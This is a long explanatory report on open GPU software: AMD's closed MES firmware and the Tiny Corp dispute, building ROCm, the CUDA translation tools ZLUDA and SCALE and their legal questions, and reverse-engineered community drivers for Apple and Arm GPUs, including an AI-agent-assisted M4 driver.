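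Triton's developers have little reason to replace ptxas, since it is free and supports new chips at launch. An open back end would matter most to people who have already replaced libcuda and want to remove Nvidia's compiler too.

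## What remains closed in AMD's open GPU software?

Firmware is the main part of AMD's GPU software that remains closed. In 2024, AMD had a public dispute with Tiny Corp, the company behind tinygrad, over one piece of that firmware, the MES scheduler.

| Part | What it does | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and communication libraries | Supply tuned GPU kernels and move data between GPUs | Open |
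| Compiler (LLVM) | Produces AMD machine code | Open |
| ROCr runtime | Prepares work inside the application's process | Open |
| amdgpu | Controls access to the GPU from inside Linux | Open |
| MES | Decides which queues occupy the hardware | Closed |
| Command processors | Read packets from the queues and start the work | Closed |
| Platform Security Processor | Checks and loads the other firmware; runs trusted programs | Closed |
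| System Management Unit | Manages clocks, voltages, temperature and resets | Closed |

Every other block depends on the security processor and the System Management Unit. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Core Driver Infrastructure*, the security processor checks that firmware has a valid signature and keeps the firmware in protected memory, where neither the driver nor the operating system can alter it. The System Management Unit manages power for the whole chip. The open driver can request a different clock speed or a reset, but closed firmware carries out the request.

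### How MES shares out the GPU

MES loads queues into hardware slots, each of which is a set of registers. Each slot belongs to a pipe, the hardware that executes a queue's commands, and a pipe runs one queue at a time. AMD's *Micro Engine Scheduler Specification* (2024) describes two levels of scheduling. MES selects which queues occupy the slots, and a hardware unit called the queue manager then selects among the queues on each pipe. MES influences the queue manager's selection by setting priorities and time limits.

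The GPU has few slots for queues. At 8 bytes per queue, one 4,096-byte page of doorbells has room for 512 queues, shared among the GPU's engines. But the graphics front end of an RDNA3 card has only two pipes with two slots each, four in all.

Suppose six programs each have one queue that always has work, and only four slots are free, all on the same pipe. MES loads four of the queues. If each turn lasts 2 milliseconds, the usual setting on Windows, MES can evict the first queue after its turn and load the fifth. Each program then runs for 2 milliseconds in every 12, ignoring the time the swaps take.

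A swap takes four steps:

1. MES tells the hardware to interrupt the queue. Compute work can stop between submissions, between launches, between groups of threads or even between instructions.
2. MES waits until a bit in the slot shows that the queue is no longer active.
3. It saves the queue's state to memory.
4. It copies another queue's state into the slot and sets the bit again.

MES loads only queues that have work waiting, so it must detect when a program adds work to an evicted queue. The program can signal this by ringing a special doorbell, or MES can check the evicted queues at regular intervals.

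A queue with real-time priority, such as one for a virtual-reality headset, stays in its slot and can keep ordinary work waiting indefinitely. Background work runs only when nothing more urgent is ready. AMD designed these rules to match Microsoft's requirements for Windows.

### When MES stops responding

The kernel driver controls MES by putting commands in a queue. Each command contains an address and a value, and MES writes the value to the address after processing the command. The driver waits for that value to appear.

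This works well if one program's GPU kernel hangs. MES tries to remove the queue from its slot, by default for up to two seconds, and if that fails, the queue can usually be reset individually. Other programs can then keep running.

If MES hangs, the driver loses its normal way to remove any queue. A bug report titled *System Crashes Instantly under Specific OpenCL Load* includes a log of this happening on a Radeon RX 7900. A graphics queue timed out, and the driver began to reset the GPU. It sent MES message 3, the command to remove a queue, and received no response. The driver then logged that it could not evict the program's queues and that MES might be in an "unrecoverable state".

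The remaining option is to reset the whole GPU. That destroys the work of every program running on it, and the reset sometimes fails. In a report on The Mail Archive, Harris Landgarten described training neural networks on a laptop chip, the Radeon 890M, with AMD's firmware from December 2025. After 10 to 20 hours, MES stopped accepting commands. A reset brought the desktop back for about 30 seconds, and then the machine turned off. Landgarten had the driver's source code and offered to test patches, but could only narrow the cause to the MES firmware or the driver's use of it.

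An MES error in a log does not prove that MES's code is at fault. In Framework Community's *AMD GPU MES Timeouts Causing System Hangs on Framework Laptop 13*, one owner posted a log in which MES failed to respond to a command to wait for a register. MES carries out this command by reading the register repeatedly until it contains the right value. If another part of the chip never supplied that value, MES would hang even if its own code was correct. MES can record its recent commands and interrupts, which would help to find the cause, but this logging is off by default.

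The fault can also be in the open driver. In July 2026 the Linux kernel mailing list thread *GPU reset when running the ROCm hsa runtime tests on gfx12* was about RDNA4 cards that reset during AMD's own tests. The driver was treating queues as hung without first having MES suspend them, a mistake anyone could have found and fixed in the open code. The proposed patch added the missing step in a few lines.

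AMD's engineers sometimes work around firmware faults in the open driver. On RDNA4, MES always failed to reset one kind of compute queue. Deucher's patch *drm/amdgpu/gfx12* therefore made the driver reset the queue directly until the firmware worked properly. Outsiders could also write such a patch, but it helps only where the driver has another way to reach the hardware.

### Tiny Corp's dispute with AMD

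George Hotz, who founded Tiny Corp and blogs as geohot, wanted to sell the tinybox, an AI computer with six Radeon RX 7900 XTX cards. In 2023 he complained publicly that AMD's driver crashed with two of these cards. On 7 June he reported in *A dive into the AMD driver workflow* (geohot, 2023) that AMD had sent him an unreleased version of ROCm that could run the failing tests in a loop. AMD asked him not to share it and did not explain what had been wrong.

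Hotz's main complaint then was about how AMD developed its software. The kernel driver was open source, but AMD's public repository for the ROCm version had received no changes since 19 April. He had built the latest public code before complaining, but it did not contain the fix. He asked AMD to develop the driver in public.

By March 2024 the dispute had moved to the firmware. Hotz argued that fixing bugs on a platform he did not own was not worth great effort. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, replied, "We are all in to get you a good solution," according to TechPowerUp. AMD sent new firmware within hours, and Hotz reported that a training run had lasted almost five hours without a crash.

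After a call with AMD, Tiny Corp set out its terms on 6 March in a post that igor'sLAB reproduced. It would commit to the six AMD cards only if AMD published a plan for opening the firmware and fixed a bug that affected training for MLPerf, a standard AI benchmark. Tiny Corp said the code for HDCP, which protects video from copying, could stay closed.

AMD had published no such plan two weeks later. TechPowerUp's *Tiny Corp. Pauses Development of AMD Radeon GPU-based Tinybox AI Cluster* (2024) reported on 20 March that Hotz had earlier been 70 per cent confident that AMD would open some of the firmware. Tiny Corp had since put the AMD machine on hold and was looking at Intel and Nvidia cards instead.

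In April AMD promised to publish documentation for MES in late May, then the source code, and later to open other parts of its Radeon software, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD pushes forward with its Radeon stack open-sourcing plans*. The documentation came out in May as planned. By then Tiny Corp had little use for it, because tinygrad's own driver already bypassed MES and most of the compute command processor's firmware, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD responds to buggy AI software complaints*.

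Hotz then asked AMD for two servers with MI300X accelerators to test whether its software staff had any budget or influence. In a post quoted on Hacker News in January 2025, he accepted that opening the firmware might be difficult for AMD, but saw no such excuse for refusing the servers, which anyone could buy on eBay.

Around this time, AMD was changing how it worked with outside developers. SemiAnalysis' *AMD 2.0* reported that the company set up a developer relations team in January 2025, led mainly by Anush Elangovan. That March, AMD agreed to send the two servers. In *AMD YOLO*, geohot (2025) said that AMD had passed his "cultural test" and that he had bought a quarter of a million dollars' worth of its shares, which gave him a financial interest in the company he later praised. Elangovan's Python driver, which he credited to tinygrad's example, followed a year later.

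AMD's relations with Tiny Corp improved even though AMD had not met the company's original demand. Hotz described tinygrad's AMD software as fully independent apart from LLVM, but it still ran on AMD's firmware.

### Why the source stayed closed

Legal review is the best-documented obstacle, because anything AMD releases has to clear it first. Phoronix's *AMD Says They'll Be Open-Sourcing More Of Their GPU Software Stack* reported in April 2024 that AMD had once published many hardware manuals but later put its engineering and legal resources into open drivers instead. When AMD released the MES firmware documentation, the source code still appeared to be under review, according to Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation*.

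Copy protection is probably another reason AMD keeps some code closed. AMD's security processor runs the trusted program for HDCP, and AMD has an obvious reason not to help people defeat HDCP. This is a weaker reason to withhold MES, because MES runs on a different processor and Tiny Corp had already offered to leave the HDCP code out. But MES has some connection to copy protection, because a program can mark a queue as secure for protected content. MES also follows Microsoft's scheduling specification, so AMD may have to consider Microsoft's confidential material before publishing the code.

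AMD distributes new firmware as compiled files, and the accompanying notes may identify only a commit in AMD's internal repository. A user whose training run has crashed can install the update and see whether the crashes stop, but can't look up what changed.

### What AMD has published by December 2026

AMD has published the MES specification but does not appear to have released the source code it promised in April 2024. The specification covers RDNA3 and lists the commands the driver can send and the layout of each. AMD describes it as an introduction to the scheduling architecture, not a programming guide. Readers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but the licence forbids them to copy the document or share it.

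Slashdot's *AMD Working To 'Push Rust Deep into the GPU Stack'* (2026) relayed a report in September that AMD was forming a team to write firmware, drivers and compilers in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Rust could make the firmware more reliable whether or not AMD opens it.

Publishing the source would solve only part of Tiny Corp's problem, because the GPU loads MES only if AMD has signed it. If AMD released the code for MES, an outsider who found the line that caused a hang could tell AMD exactly what to fix, and perhaps change the open driver to avoid triggering the fault. But they couldn't run their own corrected build of MES until AMD signed it. To let owners run their own versions, AMD would have to sign outside builds or let owners install their own keys.

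Readable source would still be useful for audits if it were complete. If outsiders could compile it into the same binary that AMD ships, apart from the signature, they would know that the published code was what ran. AMD's earlier source release for the security processor in its CPUs did not allow this. Hacker News commenters who had studied the code said that it did not build, that some of its functions were missing, and that the chips accepted only signed firmware anyway.

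### Building ROCm from source

Outsiders can build ROCm, but the difficulty depends on their operating system. AMD's build system, TheRock, brings ROCm's separate components together in one project and can also build PyTorch. It entered production with *ROCm 7.14* in 2026. According to the conference talk *ROCm on the rocks*, releases used to be several weeks apart, whereas TheRock produces a new build every night.

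To build the ROCm Core SDK on Ubuntu 24.04, the user installs 13 standard packages, downloads the source, sets up a Python environment and starts the build. AMD warns that small differences between operating systems cause most failures. AMD's *Build the ROCm Core SDK from source* recommends the company's ready-made packages to everyone except contributors and people who need a custom build.

People with other systems have had more trouble. In April 2026 a developer wrote on Hacker News that porting TheRock to stagex, a Linux distribution for users who don't trust binaries compiled by others, took about a week. The runtime would not build without more than 30 additional packages and AMD's heavily modified version of LLVM. Another developer tried the same on Alpine Linux and gave up after about a dozen packages. A third could not build TheRock on newer releases of Ubuntu.

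One cause is that AMD bundles its own copies of many system libraries so its packages install easily on different machines. A TheRock developer quoted in the thread said AMD allowed builds with the system's libraries but did not test them. Stagex and Alpine also use a different standard C library from Ubuntu's, so these two attempts were harder than an ordinary build. The attempts show that the source is usable, but that AMD maintains the build mainly for the systems it tests.

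AMD develops ROCm itself fully in the open. The stagex developer, who wanted a build that anyone could reproduce exactly for work with strict security requirements, praised AMD for this. But TheRock does not compile the firmware from source, so even on a machine where the owner has built every ROCm library, the GPU still starts with binaries that AMD compiled and signed.

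## Can CUDA programs run on other makers' GPUs?

Many CUDA programs can run on AMD GPUs without changes to their source code, though large AI programs often need libraries that don't yet work there. The two main tools are ZLUDA and SCALE. ZLUDA, an open-source project by Andrzej Janik, translates the PTX in a compiled program. SCALE, from the London company Spectral Compute, recompiles the source code.

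ZLUDA can therefore run a closed-source commercial program, as long as the program includes PTX, whereas SCALE requires the source code.

AMD has its own alternative, HIP, a programming interface that closely resembles CUDA. A tool called HIPIFY converts much of a CUDA program to HIP, but programmers have to convert the rest by hand and then often maintain two versions.

### One call and one GPU kernel

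ZLUDA's *Quick start* uses a small CUDA program that adds 1 and 2 on the GPU with a single thread. ZLUDA could not yet run this program, so the log in the manual comes from Nvidia's driver, but it shows the calls that ZLUDA has to handle. Nvidia's compiler has put both SASS and PTX in the program file. ZLUDA is designed to run such a program as follows:

1. The user starts the program with a setting that makes Linux search ZLUDA's folder first for shared libraries. The program asks for libcuda and gets ZLUDA's version.
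2. The program loads its GPU code. An AMD chip can't run the SASS, so ZLUDA reads the PTX, in which the line `add.s32 %r3, %r2, %r1` does the addition.
3. ZLUDA converts the PTX to LLVM's intermediate language, and LLVM produces AMD machine code. ZLUDA saves the result for later runs.
4. The program calls `cuLaunchKernel` with the number of threads and the location of the arguments. ZLUDA makes the equivalent call to HIP, and AMD's software puts the work in a queue.

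Even this small program calls functions that Nvidia does not document, which it finds through tables of addresses inside libcuda. ZLUDA's developers call these functions the "Dark API" and have to imitate them too. *Cross-Vendor GPU Programming* (Pavlidakis, Kitching and colleagues, 2025), a paper by SCALE's developers, argues that this makes tools like ZLUDA fragile, because Nvidia could change the tables at any time.

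SCALE compiles the same source with its own compiler, a modified version of LLVM's. Spectral named the command nvcc, like Nvidia's compiler, so that existing build scripts would find it. The compiler converts the addition to LLVM's intermediate language and then to AMD machine code, without going through PTX. The launch becomes a call to SCALE's version of the CUDA runtime, which Spectral built on HSA, the interface to AMD's ROCr runtime.

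Build scripts often specify an Nvidia chip generation, such as sm_86. SCALE has a separate installation folder for each AMD target, and within that folder the Nvidia name refers to the AMD chip.

### Groups of 32 and 64 threads

An Nvidia warp always has 32 threads, but on some AMD GPUs, including the Instinct accelerators, the equivalent group has 64. The difference matters when threads in a group exchange data. In a "ballot", for example, each thread supplies a yes or no, and every thread receives all the answers as the bits of one number.

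Suppose threads 3 and 40 vote yes. On an Nvidia GPU, thread 40 is number 8 in the second warp, so the first warp receives 2³ = 8 and the second receives 2⁸ = 256. On a GPU that groups threads in 64s, all 64 threads receive 2³ + 2⁴⁰. If the program stores this in a 32-bit variable, the 2⁴⁰ term is lost and they all get 8.

SCALE can treat each group of 64 threads as two groups of 32, which preserves the original results. Programmers can also choose to use the full group of 64, in which case the compiler warns them about code that seems to assume 32 threads. ZLUDA supports only Radeon cards from the RX 5000 series onwards, which can run groups of 32. Its developers say AMD's server GPUs are too different to support without a lot of work.

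Moving data between threads can also be slow. Spectral Compute's *Ahead-Of-Time Compilation of CUDA for HPC platforms*, a set of slides from April 2026, describes two ways to do it on AMD hardware. One can rearrange the data in any order but goes through the shared-memory hardware, while the other takes almost no time but supports only certain fixed patterns. SCALE looks for CUDA operations that match the fixed patterns, and sometimes chains several patterns together.

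### PTX inside the source code

CUDA programmers sometimes write PTX instructions directly in their C++ code to reach features that the language doesn't offer. HIP doesn't accept these instructions, so someone has to replace them by hand.

One such instruction, `lop3`, performs any logical operation on three numbers, bit by bit. An eight-bit code selects the operation. To find the code, the programmer applies the operation to the constants F0, CC and AA (in hexadecimal). For (x AND y) XOR (NOT z), this gives

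(F0 AND CC) XOR (NOT AA) = C0 XOR 55 = 95.

SCALE works out the operation from the code and replaces `lop3` with two instructions for an RDNA3 card.

Matrix instructions are harder to convert. In April 2026 Spectral said that converting them was its next step, and showed an example in which one Nvidia matrix instruction became eight AMD ones, plus other instructions to rearrange the data.

Nvidia's compiler has already merged these fragments with the rest of the PTX, so ZLUDA doesn't have to treat them separately. But it needs a translation for every PTX instruction that a program uses. According to its change list, ZLUDA added several important translations only in version 6, released in June 2026, including those for matrix instructions and for the additions with carry that programs use for very large integers.

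### Getting the same numbers

Two GPUs can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, depending on when they round. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 as 0 if it rounds after the multiplication, because 1.0201 becomes 1.02. If it does both steps in one instruction and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0001. A compiler that merges or splits such operations can therefore change a program's results.

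In PTX, each floating-point instruction can specify its own rounding and treatment of extremely small numbers. On AMD GPUs, these are settings that stay in force until the program changes them. ZLUDA's compiler therefore has to insert instructions that change the settings where needed, without adding so many that they slow the program down.

SCALE must also reproduce the quirks of Nvidia's compiler, nvcc, because CUDA has no formal specification. Some C++ code that nvcc accepts is rejected by LLVM's ordinary CUDA compiler. In one of Spectral's examples, nvcc ignores the starting value of a variable in shared memory without warning. SCALE has a mode that follows nvcc's rules so that existing programs compile.

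### Replacing the closed libraries

Neither tool can translate cuBLAS, because Nvidia ships it as SASS, without source code. Both redirect calls to AMD's libraries. When a program calls cuBLAS to multiply matrices, ZLUDA passes the call to rocBLAS, AMD's equivalent. It sends cuDNN calls to MIOpen, AMD's neural-network library.

This works only if AMD's library is installed and has a matching function. AMD's official HIP package for Windows does not include MIOpen, so cuDNN fails to load there unless the user installs one of AMD's nightly builds.

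According to Spectral, SCALE covered all of cuBLAS and three quarters of Nvidia's libraries for sparse matrices and for solving equations by April 2026. Support for cuDNN was less complete, and TechSpot reported in July 2026 that Spectral was still working on it and on support for other specialised libraries.

### What runs, and how fast

| Tool | Program | GPU | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
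| ZLUDA | Training a network with 2.2 million parameters | Radeon RX 9060 XT | September 2026 | 13,278 steps per second |
| ZLUDA | Mafia II, a 2010 game, with physics effects | AMD Radeon | June 2026 | 80.2 frames per second, up from 26.2 without ZLUDA |
| SCALE | GROMACS | Instinct MI210 | May 2025 | About as fast as HIP |
| SCALE | 14 Rodinia benchmarks | Instinct MI300X | May 2026 | 6.19 times as fast as HIP on average |
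| SCALE | Rodinia benchmarks | Nvidia B300 | May 2026 | 0.98 times as fast as Nvidia's nvcc on average |

ZLUDA's manual says that llama.cpp runs at native speed if the user compiles it with cuBLAS enabled, but gives no measurements. PyTorch was the ZLUDA developers' top priority in 2025, and ZLUDA version 6 contains many fixes for it.

The best recent test used LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library. 凤凰网's *NVIDIA护城河被撬开！AMD显卡Windows上成功跑通CUDA* (2026) reports that a developer called Speedstu used ZLUDA on Windows with an AMD GPU to train a small network by reinforcement learning. The training worked, but the program ran much faster after Speedstu rewrote it without LibTorch and ZLUDA. cuDNN, Nvidia's TensorRT library and NCCL did not work. cuDNN probably failed because Speedstu used AMD's official HIP package, which lacks MIOpen. Without NCCL, ordinary CUDA training software can't spread a model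 over several GPUs.

The frame rates KitGuru reported for Mafia II show that ZLUDA can make old CUDA code useful on a Radeon card, but they are little evidence of how well it runs AI programs.

SCALE has a longer record with scientific software. In March 2025 Pavlidakis and colleagues used it to run 13 projects on AMD GPUs, including some with no AMD version, such as the similarity-search library Faiss. SCALE then covered only 47 per cent of the CUDA runtime's functions, which was enough because most programs use the same small set. By April 2026 it covered 90 per cent, and Spectral was testing it on 23 open-source projects.

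SCALE's speed depends on the program. Pavlidakis and colleagues found it about as fast as AMD's compiler on the Rodinia benchmarks, a set of small scientific programs, but slower on llama.cpp and on the password cracker hashcat. *SCALE Benchmark case study* (Kitching, 2025) compares SCALE with the HIP version of GROMACS, which simulates molecules. SCALE was much faster where the HIP version lacked GPU code and used the CPU, and about as fast elsewhere.

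The 2026 results in Spectral Compute's *A better CUDA toolchain* look much more impressive, but the average speedup of 6.19 over HIP is distorted by one benchmark, which SCALE ran 33.8 times as fast. If 6.19 is a simple average, the other 13 benchmarks average about 4.1. SCALE was no faster than HIP in four of the 14. Both compilers use LLVM to produce AMD code, so the largest gaps probably reflect poor HIP versions of the programs as well as SCALE's strengths.

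SCALE's main limitation for AI in mid-2026 was its lack of PyTorch support. Spectral had expected to add it early in the second quarter, but in July TechSpot still described it as planned.

### Who paid for ZLUDA

Janik began ZLUDA in 2020, while working at Intel, to run CUDA programs on Intel GPUs. Intel considered backing the project but declined, and Janik stopped work on it in 2021. According to Phoronix's *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm*, AMD hired him as a contractor in 2022 to adapt it to AMD GPUs. They kept the work secret, and ZLUDA identified the card to programs only as "Graphics Device" so that uploaded benchmark results would not reveal the project.

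AMD ended the funding in early 2024 without releasing a product. Janik's contract allowed him to publish the code in that case, and he did. That August, AMD made him withdraw it, so he had to return to older code and rebuild what AMD had paid for. A year later, ZLUDA supported only Geekbench, a benchmark program.

By then Janik had a new sponsor, whom he did not name. That funding has also ended, Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 in *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*. ZLUDA is now a weekend project, and Janik works on what he enjoys most, including support for old games. PyTorch support will therefore probably improve more slowly unless others contribute.

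### What Nvidia's licence forbids

NVIDIA's *EULA* (2025), the licence for CUDA 13.0, bars users from reverse-engineering, decompiling or disassembling anything they produce with the toolkit "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Another clause bars reverse engineering of the toolkit itself, and a third limits its use to developing applications for systems with NVIDIA GPUs.

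The translation clause has been in the online licence since 2021. It drew attention in March 2024, when a software engineer noticed it in the files that CUDA installs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024) suggested that Nvidia was aiming at ZLUDA and at Chinese GPU makers that advertise CUDA compatibility.

A licence is a contract and binds only those who accept it. Someone who downloads ZLUDA and a finished program to run on their AMD card may never have agreed to Nvidia's terms. A ZLUDA developer who compiles test programs with Nvidia's nvcc has agreed to them, and so has a software company that uses nvcc. If that company compiled a program specifically for customers using ZLUDA, it could break the clause about Nvidia GPUs without reverse-engineering anything.

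It is also unclear whether ZLUDA's method counts as reverse engineering. PTX is a documented language, and ZLUDA compiles it to machine code much as ptxas does. But Nvidia could argue that the clause covers taking PTX out of a finished program to run it on another maker's chip.

SCALE is in a safer legal position because it compiles a programmer's own source code, which is not output from Nvidia's toolkit. Spectral Compute's *Unpacking SCALE* (2024) says that the company built SCALE in a "cleanroom environment" without Nvidia's tools. In June 2026 Spectral joined Inception, Nvidia's programme for start-ups. This suggests that Nvidia doesn't regard Spectral as an enemy, but it doesn't settle the legal question.

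### The law on compatibility

European Union law gives reverse engineers more protection than Nvidia's licence does. The 2009 Software Directive lets anyone with the right to use a program decompile it if this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with it. They may decompile only the parts they need, and only if the information isn't already readily available. They may also study a program by observing it as it runs, which is how ZLUDA's developers log calls to Nvidia's driver. Contract terms that take away these rights are void.

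The directive protects the search for information needed for compatibility, but it doesn't settle every question about ZLUDA. ZLUDA also translates the application itself, whose copyright usually belongs to another company, so that company's licence matters too. Nvidia's licence specifies Delaware law, and a European court would have to decide how far to apply that clause.

American courts have mostly treated compatibility as a matter of fair use, an exception to copyright. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court allowed a games company to disassemble Sega's code because the company had no other way to learn what its games needed to run on Sega's console. The same court ruled similarly in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a case about software that ran PlayStation games on ordinary computers. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of the declarations for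 Java's programming interface was fair use. The ruling helps projects that reimplement CUDA's functions under the same names.

But fair use is a defence against a copyright claim and doesn't necessarily excuse breaking a contract. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another appeals court enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering. A developer in the United States who has accepted Nvidia's terms therefore runs a greater risk than one who has never used its toolkit.

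### What still comes from AMD

ZLUDA and SCALE can let CUDA programs run without Nvidia's hardware, drivers or libraries, but Nvidia still decides what CUDA contains. Spectral Compute's *Frequently asked questions* argues that Nvidia can't easily remove existing functions, because that would break its customers' programs. Nvidia can still add new functions, and the independent projects then have to catch up.

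Both tools also leave the user dependent on AMD. ZLUDA needs AMD's driver and HIP software, while SCALE needs AMD's kernel driver, HSA and, for now, libraries such as rocBLAS. Spectral says it can support a GPU sooner if ROCm already does. Neither project replaces AMD's closed firmware, so a hang in MES can still stop a CUDA program on a Radeon card.

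## What have community drivers achieved on Apple, Arm and Qualcomm GPUs?

Community developers have written drivers for Apple, Arm Mali and Qualcomm Adreno GPUs that pass the graphics industry's conformance tests. The developers began without the vendors' documentation, though Arm and Qualcomm later helped. The drivers can run desktops, games and small AI models, but these GPUs are far slower than the accelerators that train large models.

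| | Apple | Arm Mali | Qualcomm Adreno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Asahi's, not yet part of Linux | Panfrost for older GPUs, Panthor for newer ones | msm |
| Vulkan driver | Honeykrisp | PanVK | Turnip |
| Help from the vendor | None | Arm, since 2020 | Qualcomm engineers contribute code |
| Vulkan conformance | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 on the 700 series, 1.3 on the 600 series |
| Newest GPUs supported | M2 family | Mali-G1 Pro | 800 series |
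| Vendor firmware | Always | On newer GPUs | Always on these series |

### How to reverse engineer a GPU

Like Nvidia's and AMD's drivers, these have a user-mode part and a kernel part, and the interface between the two differs for each GPU family, as Asahi Linux's *Tales of the M1 GPU* (2022) explains. Alyssa Rosenzweig began with the user-mode part for Apple's M1 and drew a triangle in January 2021, less than a month after starting. Rosenzweig wrote the shaders (GPU kernels for drawing) by hand in machine code (*Dissecting the Apple M1 GPU, part II*, 2021). The program called Apple's kernel driver exactly as Metal, Apple's graphics library, does.

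To find out what the commands mean, a developer compares many small experiments:

1. Run a test program that fills the screen with black, and copy the memory that the vendor's driver shares with the GPU.
2. Run it again unchanged. Anything that differs between the two copies, such as an address or a counter, is noise.
3. Change one thing, for example from black to red. The red value goes from 0 to 1, and a 32-bit floating-point 1 is 3F800000 in hexadecimal. If a word in the commands changes from 00000000 to 3F800000, it probably sets the amount of red.
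4. Write code that fills in this word itself, and check the picture.

Some of this work can be done without the GPU. Collabora's *Writing an open source GPU driver without the hardware* (2022) describes testing a driver for a new generation of Arm's Mali GPUs on an M1 Mac. A fake kernel driver accepted commands without executing them. The developer could still compile thousands of shaders per second and inspect the resulting memory. If it looked like the memory that Arm's driver produced, the test would probably pass on a real chip.

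The kernel driver is harder to study because it controls the hardware directly. Asahi Linux, the project that brought Linux to Apple's chips, runs macOS under a small hypervisor called m1n1, which records each time Apple's drivers read or write the hardware's registers. Lilian writes in *The forgetful CPU (Linux on M4)* that Linux support for earlier Apple chips was largely based on these recordings.

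The final check on a driver is a conformance suite from Khronos, the industry group behind OpenGL and Vulkan. Developers submit the results to Khronos for official recognition. Asahi's driver passed tens of thousands of tests for OpenGL ES 3.1, the version of OpenGL for phones and other small devices, according to Asahi Linux's *The first conformant M1 GPU driver* (2023). The suite for Vulkan 1.3 has about half a million tests.

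The test suite finds faults that ordinary use may not. Collabora's *Taming the Panthor* reports that most of the faults the suite exposed in a Mali driver were timing errors between the CPU and GPU or involved rare combinations of data formats and operations. A driver that passes every test may still be slow.

### Asahi Linux on Apple GPUs

Hector Martin started Asahi Linux in December 2020 and publicly asked experienced Linux developers for advice. Rosenzweig, then a student who also worked on Mali drivers at the software company Collabora, meant only to offer a few pointers, according to Rosenzweig (2025). Rust for Linux's *Apple AGX GPU driver* lists a team of four: Rosenzweig wrote the OpenGL driver and compiler, Asahi Lina wrote the kernel driver, Dougall Johnson studied the instruction set with Rosenzweig, and Ella Stanforth worked on Vulkan.

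Asahi Linux's developers had a conformant OpenGL ES 3.1 driver for Apple's M1 and M2 by August 2023. The Vulkan driver, Honeykrisp, came much faster. Its developers started from NVK's code, and Asahi Linux's *Vulkan 1.3 on the M1 in 1 month* (2024) announced full conformance after a month's work. Honeykrisp was conformant to Vulkan 1.4 on the day Khronos released it. Rosenzweig's *Vulkan 1.4 sur Asahi Linux* also reports conformance to OpenGL 4.6 and OpenCL 3.0.

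All of this runs on Apple's firmware. Apple pairs each version of the GPU firmware with a version of macOS, so it can change the interface between the two at any time. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) for Linux 7.2 explains that the project therefore targets one macOS version per hardware generation: 13.5 for the M1 and M2, and 14.8.3 for the M3. The GPU kernel driver is still outside the official Linux kernel.

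Support for Apple's newer chips has come more slowly. Apple changed the GPU considerably in the M3, and a new group of contributors is reverse engineering it. By November 2026 they could start the M3's GPU and draw a triangle, according to Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) for Linux 7.3. The rest of the M3's hardware works nearly as well as that of the M1 and M2.

On the M4, macOS won't start without the Secure Page Table Monitor, a protected program that manages memory, and m1n1 couldn't run it. The developers eventually made m1n1 emulate the special processor modes the monitor needs. They can now trace macOS on the M4 and M5, but they have no GPU driver for either chip. According to AppleInsider's *Initial basic M4 support coming to Linux 7.4* (2026), Linux 7.4 should start on an M4 but do little more.

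### An AI-assisted driver for the M4

Two developers outside Asahi, Cody Ho and Niklas Sheth, got further on the M4 by using AI agents. In about a month they built an OpenGL ES 3.0 driver for the M4 Mac mini and the MacBook Neo, a laptop with Apple's A18 Pro chip. In *I Came, I Prompted, I Left Part 2*, Ho describes a Linux kernel driver and a complete user-mode driver with its own shader compiler. The month doesn't include work on the hypervisor, which Ho had written earlier.

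Ho found the firmware interface the most annoying part. In Ho's account, Apple in effect cut a kernel driver in half and moved one half into the GPU. The two halves communicate through structures in shared memory. These structures mix values that only the firmware may change with values that the kernel driver must supply. The A18 Pro has 1.5 times as many of these structures as the M1 and twice as many pointers.

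Ho told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to watch what macOS did, replay it, and then do the same without macOS. Codex waited for the first "kick", the signal to the firmware that there is work to do, and saved the GPU's entire memory. After a reboot, it copied everything back, sent the same kick and saw the output pages change. It then replaced the saved pages with data from its own code, a few at a time, until it no longer needed anything saved from macOS.

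This worked for drawing jobs that Codex prepared before the firmware started. The firmware marked later jobs as finished without doing them. Ho found that Codex was replaying a recording made long after start-up, when the firmware had already handled many events. When given the first recording after start-up instead, Codex almost immediately found that a one-byte descriptor was missing.

Getting compute to work took longer. macOS normally starts compute work only after a lot of drawing, so the first clean recording was 336 MB, or more than 20,000 of Apple's 16 KB memory pages. Codex spent over a week trying to rebuild the structures from it and failed. Another Codex session suggested starting macOS without its graphical desktop, running one tiny compute program as early as possible and recording only that. Codex decoded this recording within hours and had compute working within days. It never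 found out why its earlier code had failed, although that code looks very similar to the working version.

A third problem, drawing scenes with too many triangles for the GPU's buffer, affects only graphics.

Ho and Sheth's result is good evidence that AI can shorten this kind of work, although Ho still had to step in when Codex kept replaying the wrong recording. They also benefited from the approach others had developed for the M1, and OpenGL ES 3.0 is an older and smaller standard than the ones Asahi's drivers pass.

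The driver is available in Gravity Linux, which Ho and Sheth split off from Asahi because of a disagreement over AI. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть за месяц помогла написать графический драйвер для Mac M4*, explains that Asahi bans substantial AI-generated contributions, partly because of copyright and uncertainty about the code's origin. Gravity allows them but requires contributors to disclose them, and it may ask for the agents' logs. No person or model that has studied Apple's disassembled code may use that knowledge directly to write the replacement. Ho and Sheth say they used only hardware traces and their own shaders, and that a friend documented the Apple code they could not avoid.

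The first release, in September 2026, also supports OpenGL 3.3, but only on the M4 Mac mini. It does not yet support Vulkan. Rudra (2026) reports in *Distro With an Expiry Date?* that sleep, Thunderbolt and USB-C display support are missing and that shutting down is unreliable. Ho and Sheth want to move the code into Linux and Mesa, but Ho expects it to need serious testing, reworking and human review first. Reviewers may find the compute code especially hard to judge, since even its author can't explain why one version works and the other doesn't.

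### Arm's help with Mali

Arm licenses its Mali GPU designs to companies that make chips for phones, televisions and small computers. Rosenzweig began Panfrost, the open Mali driver, in 2017 while still in high school. Arm started supporting the project in 2020. According to Collabora's *A helping Arm for Panfrost*, that support helped the developers bring the driver for Bifrost, the second Mali generation they covered, to production quality.

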